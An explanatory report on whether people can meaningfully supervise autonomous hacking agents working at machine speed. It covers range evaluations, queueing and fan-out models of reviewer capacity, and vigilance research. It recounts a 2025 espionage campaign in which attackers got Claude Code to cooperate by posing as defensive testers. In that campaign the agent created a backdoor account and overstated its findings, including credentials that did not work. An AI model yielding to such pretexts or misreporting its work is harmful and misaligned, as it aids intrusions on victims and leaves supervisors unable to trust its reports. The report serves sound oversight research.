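# Human Oversight of Autonomous Cyber Agents at Machine Speed

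## What an autonomous cyber agent does and what its supervisor is asked to do

An autonomous cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of steps to attack or defend a computer network without a person choosing each step. Security firms use these agents to look for weaknesses in their clients' networks, and governments use them to measure how dangerous new AI models have become. Spies also use them, and in 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported an espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI. In most lawful uses, a supervisor is responsible for watching the agent while it works and for approving, redirecting or stopping it. But agents work at machine speed, meaning they act faster than a person can read and judge each action, which raises the question of whether the supervisor can still change what happens.

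### From reconnaissance to execution

Most current agents consist of a large language model, which only produces text, and software that turns the text into actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls this software the harness and describes the loop it runs. The model plans the next action, the harness carries it out with the available tools, the result goes back to the model as text, and the loop repeats. For a hacking agent, an action is typically a command, such as one to scan a set of addresses, try a password or run a program on a particular machine.

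An operation has three stages. In reconnaissance, the agent finds out which machines answer, what software they run, and who has accounts on them. In exploitation, it uses a flaw to get in, such as a bug in a program or a password left in a file. In execution, it acts on the systems it has reached, for instance by copying data or changing settings. Practitioners often divide the sequence into more stages. Booz Allen, a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, lists seven in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), including separate stages for stealing credentials, raising the intruder's privileges, and moving to other machines. The longer list makes it easier to see that the three stages repeat. An agent that has broken into a mail server can see parts of the network that were hidden before, and it starts reconnaissance again from there.

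Nobody can write out an autonomous cyber agent's steps in advance, because each one depends on the result of the last. Suppose a scan turns up an old file server. The agent tries a known flaw, gets in, and finds a backup script containing an administrator's password, which it uses in its next command. An hour earlier, neither the agent nor its supervisor could have written that command or known which machine it would target.

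A supervisor who approves an agent's plan in the morning learns little about what the agent will be doing at noon. Single actions are also hard to judge. A login to a database server looks the same in the record whether the password came from the client's own file server, which the agent was allowed to access, or from a contractor's laptop, which it wasn't. Reid and colleagues point out that in long tasks, early errors compound over every later step.

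The dependence does give the supervisor some leverage, since blocking one step also blocks any step that needs its result. The supervisor has less leverage when the agent can find another way to proceed, and agents are getting better at that. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, measures whether a model can carry out an attack from end to end and recover when a step fails. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on its scenario tests rose from 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

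### What agents can do at the end of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, evaluates agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for them to attack. One of these, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, just over half of the total.

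By December that had changed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the institute's hardest range, a better defended network whose builders had not deliberately left a way in. Both OpenAI models in the title took over the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took about five hours, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The agents were told to recover the stored form of the password for the research network's main administrator account, but not how to do it. Their work was a fairly pure example of the chain of dependent steps. AISI said they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools, in a passage quoted by Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's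 hardened cyber range*.

The conditions favoured the agents. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's machines ran automated protection software, but there was no security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's networks and handles its alerts, to respond to the attacks. Some Windows protections were off and the software patches were a few months old. A misconfigured router also let the agents pose as machines inside the network and skip the outer ring of hosts they were meant to break into first.

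That last slip matters for oversight as well as for scoring. A specialist security company had helped AISI build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review its security design, but the range still had the opening. A supervisor who relied on the design documents would have been watching the wrong place.

Zorz gives a median run time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168, and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. No person was supervising these runs, but one would have had hours to step in. The difficulty is the amount of material to follow in that time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, or about 1,300 a second. Much of this was presumably the model re-reading its own earlier record. But even if only one token in a hundred was new, the new text from this single agent came at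 more than twice the speed at which people usually read.

### The supervisors and what each has to prevent

Penetration testers attack a client's network with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The client authorises a scope, which sets the systems, methods and times allowed for the test. A tester who supervises agents has to keep them within that scope and also prevent them from doing damage inside it, because permission to test an ordering system does not cover crashing it.

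Network defenders have a harder version of the same problem, which Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, described in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026). *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his argument that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, because the exploit either works or it doesn't, and that a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defence has no such signal, and defensive agents act on the live systems they are supposed to protect. A patch that takes down the company's remote access, or a firewall rule that cuts off a business function, causes the kind of outage the defender is meant to prevent. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it.

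The diagnosis seems right, but machine speed makes the remedy difficult. Chismon acknowledges that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem. In the meantime, Chismon advises starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and judging every further step by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

Evaluators, such as AISI's staff, run agents to find out what they can do. They often give the agents more freedom than an ordinary customer would get, and they have to prevent tests from affecting real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that did so in July 2026. Military operators have authority to do harm, but only to a particular target, and they have to confine the effects to that target. NotPetya, the malware that Russian military intelligence released against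 Ukraine in 2017, is an example of failure. It contained no AI, but it spread to shipping, drug and food companies around the world.

The consequences of stopping differ between these jobs. A penetration tester who is unsure can halt everything and lose an afternoon, but a defender who halts an agent in the middle of an attack may let the attacker take over the network. So "when in doubt, stop" is good advice for the tester and the evaluator, but much less obviously good for the defender.

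### In the loop and on the loop

A supervisor can be in the loop, where the agent waits for approval before it acts, or on the loop, where the agent proceeds unless the supervisor intervenes. The NCSC makes the same distinction in its interim advice on AI agents, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates to 20 August 2026. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* also gives the NCSC's third category, human out of the loop, where the agent runs without human review.

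Supervisors in the loop and on the loop step in at different points in the agent's cycle of planning, acting and observing. The harness stands between the model's plan and the action, so it can hold a command until a supervisor in the loop approves it, which lets the supervisor prevent a bad action. Reid and colleagues describe approval checkpoints of this sort. A supervisor on the loop reads a record of actions that the harness has already carried out or is carrying out now, and can usually only cut short the consequences of a bad action, which is not always enough.

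Many deployments mix the two. The NCSC advises organisations to specify when an agent should stop and ask for approval, which implies that it otherwise acts without asking. For riskier uses, Turner reports, the agency wants named people responsible for the agent, real-time monitoring and a way to halt it immediately.

### Forty agents and one supervisor

For example, a company hires a security firm to test its network. The firm runs 40 agents, each of which takes one action every ten seconds, and one supervisor is responsible for all of them. The scope covers the company's servers and office computers but excludes the payroll system and anything that belongs to a supplier.

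At this pace, 40 agents take four actions a second, or 14,400 an hour. These numbers are illustrative. Real agents work unevenly, waiting minutes for one scan to finish and then sending a burst of commands, and a firm might run three agents or three hundred.

If the supervisor is in the loop, approving every action, and each decision takes ten seconds, the supervisor can clear 360 actions an hour. One agent would take that many alone, so a client who has paid for forty agents gets the work of one. If the supervisor is instead on the loop, watching and able to intervene, the test runs at full speed. But an agent that logs in to a supplier's machine will take its next action there ten seconds later, and by then the other 39 agents will have added 39 more lines to the supervisor's screen.

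### When oversight is substantive

Neither arrangement guarantees that the supervisor makes any difference. A person in the loop may click "allow" on everything, while a person on the loop may catch the one action that mattered. Oversight is substantive if it changes what happens when an agent is about to do something wrong. This requires the supervisor to have the relevant information, enough time, enough skill, and the power to change the outcome. If any of these is missing, the oversight is nominal, and events go as they would have without it.

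In the supplier example, one of the forty agents has found a password that works on the supplier's machine and is about to use it. The supervisor's screen shows a login and a numerical address, but not that the address belongs to a supplier. Even an expert with all afternoon to think and the ability to stop the agent would let the login proceed, because they would lack that information.

Even if the screen names the supplier, the supervisor may not have *time* to act. The supervisor would recognise the problem at once, but when the line is one of forty that arrive in the same ten seconds, the agent can copy the files before the supervisor reaches it. In another case, the agent waits for approval and shows its exact command, but the supervisor lacks the *skill* to tell whether that command reads a database or locks it. More time would not help much here.

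A supervisor can lack *power* for mundane reasons. The supervisor sees the login, understands it and wants it stopped, but only a manager is allowed to halt the test, and the manager is on a plane. Or the stop button only sends the model a request to finish up.

Meeting one condition very well doesn't make up for failing another. A supervisor who doesn't know that anything is wrong won't use even a very good stop button, and an excellent display doesn't help if the supervisor can't act on it. Small changes in one condition do affect how much of another is needed, since a skilled supervisor needs less time for each decision and more information on the screen takes longer to read.

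The official advice closest to this test is earlier NCSC guidance, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, that an organisation is not ready to deploy an agent if it cannot "understand, monitor or contain" the agent's actions. Monitoring corresponds roughly to information, understanding to skill and containing to power. These three conditions omit time, which would be harmless for most software, but with forty agents time is the condition most likely to fail first.

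A supervisor who catches half of the bad actions is still worth having, and the definition allows for this because the four conditions can hold for one kind of action and fail for another. In the forty-agent test, the firm might require approval for every deletion of data, with a plain description of what would be lost, but let logins go by in a stream that nobody can follow. Its oversight could then be substantive for deletions and nominal for logins. The question "Is there a human in the loop?" is too coarse to distinguish the two.

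The conditions also have to hold when the supervisor is in the sixth hour of a shift or the second year of the job. The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they watch, and it can cause a supervisor to miss information that is on the screen. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, so even a capable supervisor may not use their own judgment. Skill degradation is the loss of ability to do a task by hand after a machine has taken it over. It particularly threatens penetration testers, who learned to judge attacks by carrying them out. Most of the research on all three comes from other kinds of work, and few experiments have put people in charge of hacking agents.

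## How many actions one person can review

The ten seconds allowed earlier for judging each action was probably too short. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 33.2 seconds per decision in an experiment on office tasks. At about 33 seconds each, one person can review 109 actions an hour, less than 1% of the 14,400 that the forty agents in the penetration test take. Reviewing every action would require more than 130 supervisors working without a pause, or over three per agent.

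Judging a hacking agent's command may well take longer than judging an email. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an approver has to keep track of the agent's goals, plan, current state and past actions. The command on the screen shows little of this. But a supervisor who gets the same kind of request all morning will speed up. Neither effect changes the result much, because one person could keep up only if the estimate were wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. Reid and colleagues note that systems of many agents can fail when oversight saturates faster than people can intervene.

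### Why delays grow before the supervisor runs out of time

Suppose the firm has its agents refer 80 actions an hour to the supervisor and carry out the rest on their own. The escalation rate, the share of actions sent to a person, is then one in 180. At 33.2 seconds each, the 80 decisions take up 74% of the supervisor's hour and leave almost 16 minutes free. An agent still waits about two minutes on average for an answer, nearly four times as long as the decision itself takes.

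The extra time comes from requests arriving unevenly. The simplest model in queueing theory has a single server (here the supervisor), requests that arrive at random, and decisions whose length varies widely around an average. If λ is the number of requests an hour and s is the average decision time in hours, the supervisor's utilisation, or share of time spent busy, is

u = λ × s

and the average time from a request to its answer is

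T = s / (1 − u)

| Requests an hour | Share of all actions | Supervisor busy | Average time to an answer | Requests open at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.35% | 46% | 1 minute | 0.9 |
| 80 | 0.56% | 74% | 2.1 minutes | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.69% | 92% | 7.1 minutes | 12 |
| 105 | 0.73% | 97% | 17.5 minutes | 31 |

Going from 80 requests an hour to 100 increases the work by a quarter and more than triples the delay, because a supervisor can only clear a backlog in spare time. A supervisor who normally gets 80 requests an hour has time for nearly thirty more, so ten extra requests arriving together take about twenty minutes to clear. At 100 an hour, there is time for only eight or nine more, so the same ten take over an hour, and another burst will probably arrive before they are cleared. The formula divides by 1 − u, the spare share of the supervisor's time, so the delay becomes very large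 as that share approaches zero.

If the agent waits for the supervisor's answer, the delay only slows its work. If the supervisor is on the loop and the agent carries on, it takes about 12 more actions in two minutes and about 42 in seven, at a rate of one action every ten seconds.

The model is crude. If every decision took exactly 33.2 seconds, the average time to an answer would fall to 1.3 minutes at 80 requests an hour and 3.8 minutes at 100. Agents also send no new requests while they wait for approval, so with only forty agents the queue would level off before it reached the length in the last row, though the test would run more slowly. Other errors make the table too optimistic. Real agents send requests in bursts, and the formula needs the mean decision time, but 33.2 seconds is the median. A few slow decisions usually pull the mean higher. With a mean of 40 seconds, the average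 time to an answer would be six minutes at 80 requests an hour, and at 100 the supervisor would never catch up.

### Fan-out: how many machines per operator

Robotics researchers started from the machines and asked how many of them one operator can handle. They call this number fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Their example is a simple robot that drives in the direction it was given until it meets a tree, then stops and waits. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to get it going again. Each robot takes up a share IT / (NT + IT) of the operator's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

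fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

A robot that runs for nine minutes (its neglect time) and then needs one minute of attention (its interaction time) has a fan-out of ten, meaning one person can supervise ten such robots. If a hacking agent needs approval for every action, its neglect time is ten seconds and its interaction time is 33 seconds, so its fan-out is 1.3, or roughly one supervisor per agent. If forty agents make 80 requests an hour in total, each asks about once every half hour, and the calculated fan-out is 55.

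Operators spend most of their interaction time thinking. Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and giving the instruction. They suspected that understanding the situation was the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robot, because the operator must do it again after every switch. Choosing a robot is also difficult. They compare the operator to a security guard whose screen shows each camera in turn, so that a fast intruder slips past. If the screen instead shows the camera with the most movement, wind-blown trees can draw it away from an intruder. A display that ranks agents by how urgently they need attention can fail in the same way.

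Neglect time applies only partly to hacking agents, because Olsen and Goodrich measured it by how well the robot does its task, which suffers when a neglected robot stops at a tree. A neglected hacking agent may keep doing its task very well while also logging in to a supplier's machine. By their definition, a more capable agent has a longer neglect time, so the formula gives a higher number of agents per supervisor, even though the agents are no less likely to leave their scope. For oversight, the relevant neglect time is how long the agent can run before it might do something the supervisor would have stopped.

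The formula also leaves out waiting. A supervisor with 55 agents would be busy every second, and at that load the queue has no limit. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added a wait time (WT) for each machine that needs attention and isn't getting it:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Adding two minutes of waiting to nine minutes of neglect time and one minute of interaction lowers fan-out from ten to four. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many machines a person can control. Waits also grow as an operator takes on more machines, so a wait measured with four machines is a poor basis for estimating the wait with forty.

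An experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or piloting experience, measured how long drones waited for their operator's attention. Each person supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences, in two half-hour sessions with either 7 or 13 events that forced a change of plan. Some drones waited because the operator was busy with another one, but most of the waiting occurred because operators hadn't noticed that a drone needed them (63% of waiting time in sessions with 7 events and 72% in those with 13). Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four displays the operator used.

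The most automated display put the operator on the loop, meaning the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This should have removed most of the waiting, but predicted fan-out still fell by 36% because operators missed other things that needed their attention. Another display warned of busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but noticing what needs attention probably matters for cyber agents too. A supervisor on the loop gets no approval request and has to find the problem first, so the two-minute queue is close to their best case.

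### Busy operators and large swarms

Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the forty-agent test, a supervisor reaches that limit at about 76 requests an hour, so the seemingly comfortable rate of 80 already exceeds it. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact*, found that busier operators of unmanned vehicles also took longer to switch their attention to the vehicle that needed it. Including this effect in a simulation made its predictions more accurate. The queue formula assumes that a supervisor is as quick and alert at 95% load as at 50%, so real delays near full load should be worse than the table shows.

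The number of agents can also change during an operation, for instance when a dozen agents start exploring a part of the network reached through a newly compromised server. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested sudden changes in swarm size with 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones, one of which vanished, and reported its colour. Adding or removing a few drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it, and removing eight or more raised it slightly. After small decreases, people still felt some of the strain of the larger swarm. Noticing a missing drone is very different from judging a command, so the study is weak evidence about hacking agents, though it does suggest adding them a few at a time.

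Neither of two studies of people supervising aircraft and robots supports a fixed limit on how many agents one person can supervise. In experiments that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, operators controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft, depending largely on how much the aircraft did for themselves. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can, based on field exercises run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final exercise in 2021, two trained commanders took shifts directing a swarm of ground and air robots through a mock town, using a virtual-reality headset as the main display. Software that estimated their workload classified them as overloaded in only 3.2% of 12,181 readings.

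The commanders managed this by ordering tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building, rather than supervising a hundred robots individually. Software chose suitable nearby robots for each tactic, and the robots planned their own routes. Much of the mission came from a plan made in advance. This is good evidence that one person can direct a very large group towards a goal, but much weaker evidence that the person would notice one robot doing something wrong. A commander could complete the mission under a tolerable workload even if a single robot searched the wrong house.

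### The espionage campaign of 2025

The spies behind the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 directed their agents in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group got Claude to cooperate by posing as a security firm doing defensive testing.

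Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At its peak it made thousands of requests, often several a second. (Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected this the next day.) People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to reach further machines, and decided which data to take.

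In one of the report's two examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, building an exploit and using it, while the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and the operator's part took 5 to 20 minutes. At 33 seconds a decision, a person can judge 18 actions in 10 minutes, while an agent making one request a second makes 3,600 in an hour.

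Those few decisions were still important. An operator who refused to approve exploitation would have kept the agent out of the network. The operators also controlled which organisations the group attacked and which data it kept. Someone running a lawful test would want to make the same decisions.

They had much less control over how the agent did its work. In the database example, by the time a person approved the final selection of data, Claude had already logged in with stolen credentials, created a backdoor account for later access and downloaded the results. Spies have no reason to object to this, but if a penetration test had prohibited creating accounts, the supervisor would have learned of the violation hours later, and only if the agent's summary mentioned it.

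The summaries were unreliable too. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* notes that people had to check the results, which slowed the campaign down. A decision every few hours therefore takes more of the supervisor's time than it appears to, because the supervisor also has to check whether the agent's account is true.

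Approving more of the individual actions might not have helped. Irregular observes that each action, such as scanning a range of addresses or testing a password, looked like ordinary security work, and that only the sequence revealed the intrusion. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point similarly argues that checking single steps in military systems misses the harm that builds up across them. A supervisor who sees only a few summaries can better judge the overall direction, if the summaries are accurate.

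All of this comes from one company's account of activity on its own service. The 80 to 90% is an estimate of effort, inferred from the pace and volume of requests, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the operators said no. The campaign shows that people can steer an attack with a handful of decisions, but it provides very little evidence about whether they could have prevented a particular mistake.

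### Does review lose defenders the race?

Some people conclude that defenders can't safely review much more than those attackers did. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, divides a decision into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. AI can cut the time needed for the first two steps to almost nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. An adversary who removes the person may be faster by orders of magnitude. In some settings, the essay argues, the review that seemed prudent in 2020 now guarantees defeat. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* adds that attackers have historically exploited flaws faster than defenders could patch them, and that autonomous agents could work through an entire sector in parallel.

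The Cipher Brief essay supports its case with figures from the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the time from a software flaw's disclosure to its first observed exploitation. According to the essay, the average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The table in Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide*, audited in May 2026, supports all of these except the last, with averages of 304 days for 2021, 21 days for 2025 and 2.4 days for 2026. The 2026 figure is based on only 44 flaws and has varied between reports. Tom's Hardware reported just over a day, and the security vendor StackHawk later reported an average below zero, meaning that exploitation typically came before disclosure.

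Part of the fall comes from the Clock's method. It groups flaws by year and counts only those that attackers are known to have exploited, about 1.5% of the total. Attackers have had eight years to exploit flaws from 2018, and a late exploit raises that year's average. A 2026 flaw that they first exploit in 2028 isn't in the data yet, so exploitation in recent years looks faster than it will when later exploits are counted.

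Exploitation in the early years may also look slower than it was. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects that almost nobody was systematically tracking exploitation in 2018. The US government's catalogue of exploited flaws started in late 2021, and the Clock uses a flaw's entry date as a sign of when exploitation began. An attack from 2018 could therefore be dated three years too late, although the Clock uses another database to find earlier dates where it can.

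The starting point is uncertain as well. The Clock counts from a flaw's publication in the US National Vulnerability Database, which comes an average of 15 days after disclosure, according to Tenable, a company that sells vulnerability scanners. Any exploit that appears during that delay looks as if it came before disclosure. The project lists this lag among its limitations.

Even so, exploitation has very probably become faster. StackHawk cites separate figures from Google's threat intelligence team, which found that attackers exploited 12% of already disclosed flaws within a day of the patch and 56% within a month. But even if the Clock's figure of 2.4 days is exactly right, a seven-minute review takes up 0.2% of that time. A company that needs a week to install a patch spends most of that time on something else, such as testing or waiting for a maintenance window. And for the 68% of the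 2026 flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of disclosure, removing the reviewer would not have stopped the first attacks. Faster patching would only have protected organisations that the attackers hadn't reached yet.

The argument is much stronger once an intruder is inside the network. At two requests a second, an attacking agent makes 840 requests in seven minutes, and a defensive agent that waits that long to disconnect an infected laptop may be too late. Disconnecting a laptop by mistake is a nuisance that someone can quickly undo, but wiping a server by mistake may be permanent, so it makes sense to sort actions by how reversible they are before deciding which need approval.

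The trade-off can be written as a rough inequality. Let p be the share of proposed actions of a given kind that are harmful (the base rate), c the share of those that the supervisor stops (the catch rate), H the cost of one harmful action, d the delay in minutes and K the cost of each minute. Ignoring good actions that the supervisor wrongly refuses, review is worth its delay when

p × c × H > d × K

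Suppose one in every hundred actions of some kind would do $50,000 of damage, and the supervisor catches 60% of the harmful ones. Each review then saves $300 on average. If review delays each action by two minutes, it is worthwhile as long as waiting costs less than $150 a minute. With a seven-minute delay the limit is about $43, so an overloaded queue can make review cost more than it saves, even if the supervisor's judgment is as good as before. When an agent is cutting off an intruder, each minute of delay is usually expensive and a wrong action does little damage, while the reverse is true when it is deleting data during routine maintenance.

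If the supervisor approves everything, c is zero and any delay is a pure loss. The Cipher Brief essay concedes that a rubber stamp adds latency without reducing the risk. It gives the example of Microsoft's "digital escorts", people in the United States who entered changes to government cloud systems on behalf of engineers in China, to satisfy Pentagon rules on foreign access. The escorts often didn't understand the changes, and in practice they approved whatever the engineers sent.

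The essay's remedy is either to slow or narrow the system until a person can actually review its actions, or to admit that the machine is deciding and design controls suited to that. For the forty agents, this means choosing about 75 requests an hour that deserve a person's judgment and finding another way to control the more than 14,000 actions that no person will review in time.

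## Watching for rare events: the vigilance decrement

A supervisor who receives seventy-five requests an hour has enough time to judge each one, but nearly all of them will be harmless, and people are poor at watching for something that rarely happens. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, when British radar operators searching for German submarines began to miss them after about half an hour on watch.

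In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators missed signals. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, describe the test he built to imitate a radar screen. A black pointer moved around a blank clock face in small steps, one each second. Occasionally it took a double step, and the observer had to press a button. The double steps were easy to see, but over a two-hour watch detections fell by 10% in the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that most later studies found a similar curve, with a steep early drop followed by a near plateau.

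Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or even remove it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so telling a supervisor to "remain vigilant" probably won't do much either.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

A detection rate can fall for different reasons, and signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers adopted in the early 1960s, helps to separate them. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain that each event gives the observer some evidence that it is a signal. For a supervisor, the signal is a harmful action. Harmful actions look more suspicious on average than harmless ones, but some harmless actions look just as suspicious. The supervisor objects when suspicion passes a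 threshold called the criterion.

Stopping a harmful action is a hit and letting it through is a miss. Stopping a harmless action is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the same as the catch rate, and the false alarm rate F is the share of harmless actions that the supervisor stops. Two numbers then describe the supervisor:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the supervisor can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The position of the criterion is c, and a higher c means the supervisor wants more evidence before objecting.

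A supervisor with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate has a good sensitivity of about 2.9 (1.28 + 1.64), but most of their alarms will be false if harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 actions, the supervisor would stop 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. At 75 actions an hour, the supervisor would see one harmful action about every 13 hours and wrongly stop about 50 harmless ones in between.

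Now suppose that later in the shift the supervisor catches only about 70% of harmful actions. The table gives three ways this could happen.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 0.18 | 1.8% |
| Higher criterion | 70% | 0.8% | 2.9 | 0.94 | 8% |
| Lower sensitivity | 70% | 19% | 1.4 | 0.18 | 0.4% |
| Not looking a fifth of the time | 72% | 4% | 2.3 | 0.58 | 1.8% |

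A supervisor whose criterion has risen can still tell good actions from bad ones, but has become reluctant to object. Feedback on misses, or a clearer idea of the harm they do, might help. If sensitivity has fallen, a rest, a slower stream or a better display makes more sense, because pressing the supervisor to object more often would mostly produce more false alarms. The supervisor in the last row judges as well as ever when looking at the screen, but d′ and c have both changed, so anyone relying on the formulas can mistake looking away for bad judgment.

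Overall accuracy can hide differences in how much evidence people demand. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that two AI advice systems can leave their users equally accurate while shifting how much evidence they demand. It also found that expertise in the subject didn't protect people from the shift.

### What declines during a watch

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which of these changes causes the vigilance decrement. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that observers raised their criterion during a watch but kept their sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague reported that sensitivity fell. The two teams used very different tasks. In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with something held in memory.

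A 1995 meta-analysis, which Klein and Feltmate describe, suggested that the loss was more general. It covered 138 experimental conditions and found lower sensitivity at the end of the watch in the vast majority, with an average effect size of 0.71, usually considered fairly large. Reading agent logs is most like the tasks that were fast, used letters or numbers, and relied on memory. Those had an average effect size of 0.76, but they made up only five of the 138 conditions.

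Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss could be an illusion. Observers in most vigilance experiments raise almost no false alarms. If they become more reluctant to respond, their false alarm rate has no room to fall, so only their hit rate drops, which lowers their calculated sensitivity. To test this, the researchers had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in the names of other animals, which provoked more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets and these lures, they found that the criterion had shifted but sensitivity hadn't fallen.

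Klein and Feltmate agree with critics who say that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older evidence, and they think it is unwarranted to dismiss sensitivity loss altogether. More recent studies have fitted curves that also allow for lapses, when the observer isn't attending at all. The first found lower sensitivity, a higher criterion and more lapses, but Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies replicated only the last two. It is therefore safer to assume that most supervisors will develop a higher criterion and more lapses. A real loss of sensitivity is more likely when the log moves fast and the scope is complicated enough to tax memory.

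Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) identify a weakness in the usual vigilance methods, which rely on responses that a target is present. Supervision on the loop has the same weakness, because a supervisor who has read an action and judged it harmless does nothing, just like one who isn't paying attention.

### Overload, underload and control

Explanations of the vigilance decrement differ over whether watching is too demanding or not demanding enough. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) compares these explanations.

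Overload theories assume that attention draws on a limited supply, which the task gradually uses up. This fits the evidence that people find vigilance tasks tiring and stressful, generally do worse when events come faster, and have slower blood flow to the brain areas involved as detection falls. But people also daydream more as time goes on, although a task that used up all the available attention should leave them less for daydreaming. In an experiment by Desmond and colleagues, performance fell less steeply in a version of the task that relied on memory than in one that didn't, even though the memory version should have drained the supply faster.

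According to underload theories, the task is so dull that attention drifts. This fits the daydreaming and would explain why a phone call helped Mackworth's observers, but it is harder to reconcile with how exhausting people find the work.

Thomson and colleagues combined the two in resource control theory. In their account, the supply of attention stays the same, but the mind naturally tends to wander. Keeping it on the task takes effort, and the ability to do so weakens with time. If the task is easy, some wandering does no harm because there is attention to spare. The theory accounts for both the effort and the daydreaming, but Thomson and colleagues designed it to reconcile those findings, so they are only weak evidence for it.

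Some of the decline may reflect changing expectations and have little to do with attention. People often start a watch expecting more signals than there are, and respond less as they learn how rare signals are. An analysis of 30 published studies, which Klein and Feltmate cite, strongly supported this as a cause of the rising criterion. A supervisor who has seen 500 harmless requests in a row has good reason to think the next one is harmless too, but a miss may do far more damage than a false alarm.

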